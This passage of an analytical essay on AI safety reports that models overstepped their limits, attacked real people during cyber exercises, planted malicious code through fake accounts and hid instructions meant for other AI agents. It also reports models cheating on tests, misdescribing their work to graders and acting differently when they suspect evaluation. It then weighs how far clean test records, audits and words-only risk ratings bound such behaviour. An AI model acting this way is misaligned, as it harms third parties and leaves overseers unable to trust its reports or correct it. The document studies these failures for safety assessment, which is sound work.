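Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, rejected the third claim. He thought that most of the risk comes from models that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but that models which only rarely have such goals also increase the risk significantly. He guessed, without much confidence, that they increase it by a factor of less than two. For example, if they raised the total risk from 6% to 10%, the factor would be about 1.7, and they would account for less than half of the total.

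The branching model helps explain how the two sides could agree about today's models and disagree about the risk. A model that lapses once in a million tasks will lapse about ten times in 10 million. If m is 0.5, those lapses lead to about 20 in total, including the original ten, and the model remains mostly aligned. If m is 1.5, they will almost certainly start a growing chain, and a model with rare bad aims could come to have them consistently. The spread that Redwood Research describes would therefore count as evidence for both sides, since the harm would come from models that began mostly aligned and became consistently misaligned.

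Rare lapses could also do irreversible harm without spreading, depending on where they occur. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls an input "dangerous" if it gives the model a real opportunity to go rogue successfully. If dangerous inputs were rare enough, a model could behave well on 99.9999% of all inputs and still behave badly on every dangerous one. But Carlsmith (2025) also argues, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that a model with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. The overall share of good behaviour therefore cannot settle the debate in either direction.

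Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, thinks a model that is only occasionally misaligned could do a lot of damage even if it is disorganised, because a model can be excellent at narrow skills such as hacking but poor at judging whether a larger plan makes sense. It might successfully carry out a dangerous step in a plan to gain power that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from models that seek power rationally, and recommends paying more attention to limiting what models are able to do.

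## Whether the remaining risk can be measured

The debate about mostly aligned models would be easier to settle if developers could measure how often a model misbehaves when it has a real opportunity. A developer could give its model thousands of jobs that offer a chance to sabotage safety research, check the results and report the share the model sabotaged. For a fairly safe model that share will probably be zero, and the developer then has to work out how much risk could remain.

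### What a clean record can show

Suppose the model completes n test jobs and sabotages none of them. If its true rate of sabotage were p and the jobs were independent, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean jobs, the 95% upper limit is 0.1%. The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero. One act of sabotage among the 3,000 jobs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

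A limit of 0.1% may still be too high. The company might want at most a 0.5% chance of any sabotage in its next 10,000 important jobs, which means a rate of no more than about one in two million per job. It would need about six million clean tests to support that figure by testing alone.

Engineers faced the problem of measuring very small risks long before AI companies did. For systems whose failure would bring down an aircraft, the usual requirement is at most about one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand machines running side by side would still need about 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates in practice.

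Butler and Finelli also considered ways to reduce the amount of testing. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, still need far too much. Running several versions of a program and taking a vote would help if the versions failed independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined that assumption.

Later writers on software safety are similarly cautious. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even this standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. Aircraft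 engineers can also cite how they designed and checked their software as evidence, but AI developers have less evidence of this kind because nobody wrote the model's weights by hand.

An AI company can test its product faster than an aircraft maker can, because it can copy its model cheaply. A million copies could accumulate three billion hours of testing in about four months. But the company would need a million realistic jobs for the copies to do at once, and any further training would change the model, so the old test record would not automatically apply to the new version.

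A company could save effort by testing only the jobs in which its model might commit sabotage. Suppose one real job in 1,000 offers an opportunity for sabotage, and the model never sabotages the rest. Then 3,000 tests on such jobs without any sabotage would indicate an overall rate of at most about one in a million. This works only if the company knows which jobs might lead its model to sabotage. Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of the misbehaviour behind its break-ins. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one, and thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

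The 3/n formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If graders catch only half of them, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean tests doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. When UK AISI measured cheating, it checked its automatic detector against examples people had found by hand. It treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the detector may miss some cases.

Evaluators can also be persuaded to doubt a correct result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, on a benchmark for cheating. The model cheated on almost none of the tasks, and when the grader flagged a few runs, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from the ones in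 its code.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, is now very common in some tests. In December 2026 AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model like this behaved perfectly whenever it had that suspicion, whatever it would do otherwise. Only 4% of the 3,000 clean tests, or 120, would then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit would be 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit the company thought it had.

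This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as before. The limit depends on how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. In a small test of this for cheating, peralice used a task designed to tempt models to cheat, and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

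If sabotage responded to suspicion as cheating did in this experiment, the 3,000 clean tests would support the following limits:

| Effect of suspicion on misbehaviour | Equivalent number of informative tests | Upper limit on the rate without suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Small, as for Fable 5.1 | About 2,800 | 0.11% |
| Large, as for Fable 5.2 | About 710 | 0.42% |
| Misbehaviour stops completely | 120 | 2.5% |

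The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line, in which case the true effect is larger than the measured one. More basically, the middle rows are not a reliable guide to a model that is hiding its aims, because such a model has a reason to stop cheating when someone is watching, while a model that cheats out of habit has no particular reason to. The bottom row is the relevant one for a model that is hiding its aims.

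*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own measure of evaluation awareness. An AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity goes through the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published document on the model's safety, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

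These percentages are not directly comparable with AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. If only the transcripts that scored 6 or more were uninformative, the limit from 3,000 clean tests would be about 0.18%. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It may have led the model to refuse to cheat, or just to remark that the task looked artificial. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the audit.

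A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse than it otherwise would. It may behave well to pass what it thinks is an alignment test, in which case the test understates the risk. But it may also feel free to attack people it thinks are simulated, and the test could then overstate the risk.

The company needs to compare how often its model suspects a test during testing with how often it does so during real work. If the model suspected a test in 96% of real jobs too, the tests would be a fairly good sample of its normal behaviour. This could happen, since some models say during real use that they are in a simulation. For this reason, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has correctly said that nothing around it is real.

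### The UK incident

Some failures in the July 2026 incident at AISI were frequent enough to count. AISI had given Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

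That is a rate of 21%, but with so few runs, a true rate from about 11% to 35% would fit the result. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

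The 21% comes from one model on one kind of exercise, with open internet access and no cyber safeguards. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. To find out what drove the behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then either continued the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses, or answered direct questions about the situation.

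After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even after all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. A tester who had only asked questions would have concluded that the models understood the limits and would respect them. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models. A company can use the size of this gap to judge how far to rely on interviews, which are much cheaper than running long tasks.

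The same researchers had trouble measuring the newest models. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models, but its reasoning also included more frequent references to the possibility that someone might be testing its alignment, and such thoughts generally led models not to attack.

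XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. In a simulated exercise based on its own break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Both explanations could be partly true, but the difference matters to a company deciding whether to deploy the newer model, because an improvement that depends on recognising tests may disappear in real use.

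### Searching old transcripts

A developer can avoid the problem of artificial tests by reviewing what its models have already done. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic announced the first results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth break-in because it covered only the tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic had overlooked some. The second search covered 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests, training runs and logs of agents working for other agents. It looked for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, so it did not depend on knowing which tests had internet access.

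The second search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample for judging the search. A search that caught only 47% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The four may also have been easier to find than an unknown case, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

Turning the incidents into a rate is harder still, because somebody has to choose what to divide by. The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts it covered. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the larger set of 481 million transcripts. Both figures are correct, but most transcripts in the larger set gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. The company needs to know how often a model attacks when it has a reason or opportunity to, and nobody has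 counted those cases.

For a single incident, a developer can partly get around this by rerunning the model many times from one point in the transcript. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model, it continued the attack in most of the runs. The restraint in the original transcript may therefore have been luck rather than a working safeguard. This method measures a failure rate, but only for a situation that the developer has already found.

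To count cases of misalignment, someone also has to decide what kind of failure each incident was. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly said that they were in a simulation. A count of misaligned break-ins made then would have been zero. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic decided that the break-ins did involve misalignment, and that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

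Anthropic got some of the new evidence by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs that the model had seen during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the original had been, so the original had probably been reasoning towards the conclusion that let it continue. Its answers to follow-up questions were not much help, because it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

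Monitoring models as they work would catch incidents sooner, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) find that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

### Ratings in words

Developers who cannot measure the risk directly have to judge it. Anthropic's Risk Report rates the risk in words, based on several kinds of evidence. This is defensible, because a probability such as 0.03% would suggest a precision that no one has and might lead people to treat a guess as a measurement, like a bank's fraud statistics.

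A judgement can also draw on evidence other than a count of test failures. Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. None of the four alone gets a stronger grade than "unlikely". Together they could still support "very unlikely", because several pieces of moderate evidence can combine into stronger evidence.

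Suppose the AI company starts with a 20% chance that its model is severely misaligned. It then makes three reassuring observations, each four times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the observations are independent, the chance falls to about 0.4%. But if all three would look equally reassuring whenever the model was good at hiding its aims, the second and third add nothing, and the chance falls only to about 6%. An expert who says "very unlikely" must have judged how far the evidence overlaps, which is probably the hardest part of the judgement to check.

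Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, is valuable here because it does not rely on the model's behavior. If researchers could reliably read whether a model thought it was in a test, or whether its stated reasons were its real ones, they would have evidence that a misaligned model could not easily fake by behaving well. Current tools fall well short of this. Even with a known incident and a specific question to investigate, Anthropic's analysis of the Mythos 5 break-in only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

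Public use also provides evidence about the remaining risk. METR (2026), in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found some of the supporting claims weak, and relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence about faults that show up in ordinary work, because customers supply a huge number of tasks that testers could not have invented. They are much weaker evidence about sabotage of safety research, because few customers give a model the opportunity for it, and a model waiting for a better chance would also have a clean record.

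Outside review can make a judgement more credible, depending on what the reviewers see. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 report for METR, they called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. The more serious limitation is that the reviewers had only the report. They could check whether its conclusions followed from its premises, but they had to take the premises largely on trust. They could not have found transcripts that Anthropic's own search had missed.

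The fourth break-in illustrates the value of wider access. Anthropic's internal investigation had missed it, and Anthropic found it while preparing transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

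METR already had high access for a different part of the August report, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold even though they had much of the same evidence.

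A rating in words can also stay the same while the evidence behind it gets weaker. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, because models were reaching the top scores on the company's best tests.

Because "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, Mowshowitz and Anthropic had no way to settle which one described the risk. For the same reason, no later event can contradict the rating, and nobody can add it to other risks or compare it with a limit. A company that stated a risk of "between one in 10,000 and one in 100 per year" would be admitting a lot of uncertainty, but it would have to explain what it would do if the upper figure were right.

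An estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be hard to check against experience. If a company puts the risk at one in 1,000 per year and nothing happens for ten years, that record would be almost as likely if the risk were one in 100. People can, however, test the company's judgement about related events that happen more often. Before releasing each new model, it could publish its probability that outsiders will find a serious incident it missed, or that the model will do something in its first six months that no test predicted.

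If the company gave twenty such events a 10% chance each, about two should occur. If eight occurred, the estimates would almost certainly be too low, since independent events with those odds would produce eight or more only about once in 2,400 tries. A model that hides its aims might cause no surprises until it acted, so a good score would not prove that the company was right about sabotage. A bad score would be more informative, because there would be little reason to trust the company's estimates of hidden problems if it kept underestimating visible ones.

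## Whether misuse and misalignment need different standards

Developers already tolerate a good deal of misuse when they release models knowing that some people will use them to write scam emails. If they may accept this risk but no residual risk of misalignment, something about a misaligned model must make its misbehavior less acceptable than a person's misuse.

### How the two adversaries compare

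The conditions that let a bank tolerate fraud hold to different degrees for the two adversaries:

| Condition | People misusing a model | A misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Number and variety | Many people with different aims and skills | Many copies of a few models |
| Knowledge of the defences | Mostly what they learn by probing from outside | Possibly the company's own code and documents |
| Independence | Partial, because attackers share methods | Low, because copies share weights |
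| Recovery | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |
| Defender's power over the adversary | Can ban accounts and report crimes | Can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |

Human adversaries are varied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, in seven areas of harm including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. The people responsible ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists, according to the US radio station WDBO.

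People who misuse models are less independent than their variety suggests. The security startup Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get models to break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, counts 4,508 participants who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. Outside a competition, this small group of skilled attackers could publish their methods for everyone else to use.

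A model that works inside the company may know much more about the defences than an outsider does, and may have written some of the monitoring code. But an outsider remembers what worked last time, while a model usually starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, unless the company gives it notes or a shared record.

Recovery does not depend on who caused the damage. For example, restoring a deleted database from a backup takes the same work whether a criminal or a model deleted it.

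A developer has more power over its model than a bank has over criminals, which is a reason to tolerate some risk of misalignment. If a hundred criminals each defraud a bank once a year, stopping one of them still leaves 99 frauds a year. But if a hundred breaches a year come from one fault in a model, the developer might prevent all the later ones by retraining or withdrawing the model. The developer can also study the model in ways that no bank could study a criminal, for instance by running it again from the moment before it misbehaved.

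This power has limits. The developer must first notice the fault, and retraining might teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Withdrawing the model is too late if it has already copied itself elsewhere or corrupted its successor. Still, if a model's misbehaviour is visible and does little damage, its developer is in a better position than a bank.

### The misuse that nobody tolerates

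Biological weapons are the clearest case of misuse that a developer cannot treat like fraud, because one successful attack could cause enormous losses that nobody could refund. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. It also covers models that could help a well-resourced team develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

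Anthropic's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers had not run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the more basic kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

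The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let staff find the problem. The classifiers would have failed for all 50,000 people at once, so this was a common-cause failure in a defence against misuse.

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most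 of the conversations were short.

This is probably right, but the review was weakest for the transcripts where an attacker could most easily have hidden. Anthropic writes that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming outside its own teams. If the 30 that staff read came from these, and one of the 378 was a real attempt to get help with a weapon, staff had about an 8% chance of reading it.

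Even a perfect review would have left a lot of uncertainty about misuse in general. By the 3/n formula, finding no attackers among 50,000 people is compatible with a rate of up to 6 in 100,000. If a product had 100 million users like these, up to 6,000 could be attackers. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against catastrophic misuse, much as it is against sabotage, because a single case could be a disaster and even a very large sample can miss it.

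Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. It also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as "low".

Developers still accept some risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block far fewer harmless requests about biology. The company checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests, but some may get through. A classifier that blocked every question about viruses would protect better against attackers, but it would be useless to doctors.

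The remaining protection is also imperfect. Gray Swan puts the chance of one attempt getting past the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 2.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 tries. One reason this figure is tolerable at all is that an attacker who gets a forbidden answer is still far from having a weapon.

### The misalignment that people tolerate every day

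At the other extreme, people already put up with a lot of minor misalignment. Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In its December 2026 results for 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, without reporting the deletion.

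A company can treat this sort of cheating much as a bank treats fraud. Suppose it gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year and each cheat costs $50 to fix. Cheating would cost the company $40,000 a year at a rate of 0.8%, and about $3.1 million at 62.8%. It could compare these sums with the price of a better model or more checking, then accept any cheating that would cost more to prevent than to fix.

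But these rates are not probabilities of catastrophe. They are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to show whether agents cheat, not over a representative sample of real work. They count a harmless shortcut the same as a destructive one. They also depend on what a model does when cheating is easy, whereas the chance of catastrophe depends on what the model does in the few situations where it could cause one. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs but can only edit photos is less dangerous than one that cheats in 0.8% of runs and grades its successor's safety tests.

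A model also doesn't have a single cheating rate. UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12.6% of cybersecurity test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, although an earlier NIST audit found it in only 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheats would fail, lowered their tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made cheating more common in four of them.

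The rate also depends on what the tester counts as cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its "ability" at chess. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on its own thinking, the model used the engine in none of five games. The model may have interpreted the original instructions differently from the tester, but that would not explain why it never disclosed using the engine.

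These rates are still some evidence about serious misalignment. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for how a model will behave when more is at stake. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high rate is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but a low rate is weaker evidence because the model could be waiting for a better opportunity.

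### Two standards in one policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has separate standards for misuse and misalignment. Both are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet them itself but gives no guarantee.

| | Chemical and biological misuse | Misalignment in high-stakes settings |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer should argue | People using the model or stealing its weights will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm | The developer's models will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely later on |
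| Likely measures | Restrictions that are hard to get around, quick detection of misuse, protection against theft | Limits on access, code review, monitoring, evidence that models lack the ability or tendency to sabotage |
| Why there is no guarantee | Attackers keep adapting | Models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests |

The misuse standard concerns the catastrophe itself, while the misalignment standard concerns an earlier act that makes a catastrophe more likely. The difference makes sense because a terrorist wants to cause the harm directly, whereas a model might only weaken a safety test and leave its successor to cause the harm.

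Neither standard requires zero risk. A model can meet the misuse standard even if it makes an attack more likely, as long as it does not do so "significantly". It can meet the misalignment standard even if it commits sabotage, as long as people can reverse it or it does not "substantially" raise the odds of catastrophe. Anthropic gives no number for either word.

The two standards are hard to rank by strictness unless both risks are in the same units. Suppose one model raises the chance of a catastrophic biological attack from 1% to 1.5%. Another has a 5% chance of sabotaging its successor's safety tests, which would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Each model adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, so anyone who cares only about that chance should find them equally bad. Stating the two risks differently does not by itself justify tolerating one more than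 the other.

The word "irreversibly" appears only in the misalignment standard, probably because a catastrophe caused by misuse would be irreversible anyway. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. This is a useful guide for planted bugs, which staff can usually remove once they find them. It is less useful for a model that copies itself to computers abroad, because staff might notice within the hour and still be unable to get the copy back.

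Misuse standards can also change. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may already give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about a definition that leaves out other routes to a weapon.

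For more advanced models, which could automate AI research, Anthropic considers misuse and misalignment together. It wants developers to argue that outside users, malicious employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it wants controls that restrict even the chief executive. At that stage, it also wants people analysing AI threats to consider that models may have manipulated much of the evidence.

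### Whether it matters who the adversary is

Richard Ngo, who had researched the question at OpenAI, argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk he described as a provocation, he pointed out that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to do something on its own. After that instruction, the agent may act exactly as it would if it had chosen the goal itself.

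The technical work overlaps too. Developers need similar systems to monitor users and to monitor models. A deceptive model that suddenly changes its behaviour poses much the same problem as a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted. One AI can also make another misbehave by sending it a message, much as a person can with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions.

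Ngo thinks it is often more useful for policymakers to know what resources an adversary has than whether it is human. Someone worried about terrorists making biological weapons might want to keep powerful models private. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and would have powerful AI anyway. Someone worried about states might therefore prefer to release models openly, so that more people could use them for defence. Similarly, a misaligned model on a single server is a different threat from one that a major military relies on.

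Ngo proposes thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Most of the time, defenders would not need to know who was in charge of a coalition. The concept fits a criminal who works with a rogue model, but leaves out harm that involves no power grab, such as an agent destroying another team's files to finish its task. Defenders also sometimes need to know who is in charge. If a model is following a criminal's instructions, banning the criminal may be enough, but if the model chose the goal itself, other copies of it may do the same.

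In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive reaches a similar view from corporate security (Nadella, 2026). He wants companies to treat every advanced model as a powerful insider, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Companies should assume from the start that the model is compromised. They should place the controls on what it can reach and do outside the model, keep a record of every meaningful action that the model cannot alter, and ensure that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. No model should be the only check on its own work.

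As in control research, the company does not have to know what kind of adversary it faces before acting. A limit on access works the same way whether a model is hostile, confused, or hijacked by an outsider. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers also supports Nadella's demand for independent records, because one flag disabled both a safeguard and the evidence that it was off.

However, external controls are much better at stopping forbidden actions than at finding faults in permitted work, such as subtly wrong safety research. Nadella explicitly sets aside the alignment problem and does not say how much risk may remain once the controls are in place.

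If the adversary matters less than it seems, it may matter more whether people can recover from the harm. A developer could then tolerate some scam emails and some cheating by agents, but set a much stricter limit for biological weapons and the sabotage of a successor model. This distinction is closer to how people already treat these risks than the one between misuse and misalignment.

The size of the harm has to count as well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 78.8% of them as negligible or minor, 17.1% as significant, and 3.4% (121 incidents) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about bad incidents than trivial ones. Losing a year of work with no backup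 is irreversible, but the loss is bounded, and a company can survive it and insure against it. The stricter limit should therefore apply to harm that is both irreversible and too large to absorb.

Developers also cannot always tell at the time which kind of breach has occurred. A planted bug is easy to remove on the day it goes in, but not after it has helped a dangerous successor pass its tests. Small breaches can also spread even after being caught, as Vaid found with cheating.

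The adversary still matters for how a developer shows that it has met the limit. A developer can test its defences against misuse by paying skilled people to attack them, and these people have good reason to try hard. When it tests its defences against a misaligned model, it usually has to rely on a model that might hold back, and perhaps on other models to interpret the results. A developer that set the same limit for both risks would therefore need a larger safety margin for misalignment, at least until it could trust these tests as much as the ones done by people.

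## How low the risk must be and who may accept it

A developer that wants a safety margin needs a risk limit to stay below. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear plants set such limits decades ago, but they did not design any of them for a risk that everyone on Earth shares.

### Limits in other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sorts risks into three bands. Under its 2001 guidance, a risk is normally unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For example, a factory that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year is under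 the upper limit, but it still has to fit a cheap valve if that would cut the risk to 1 in 50,000.

The limit for workers roughly matches the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as mining. The 1 in a million risk hardly changes anyone's chance of dying in a given year. Both figures describe the risk to one person, so HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

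Aviation regulators limit risk per flight hour rather than per person. A "catastrophic failure condition", which usually means losing the aircraft and killing many of those on board, must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that a new design should do no worse, which allows one such system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

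The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a third approach in 1986, deciding that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. For someone living within about a mile of the plant, the chance of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in any other accident, or about 1 in 2 million a year. For people within about ten miles, the extra risk of fatal cancer should be at most 0.1% of the existing risk, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. These goals guide the regulator, and a plant does not lose its licence just because an estimate exceeds them.

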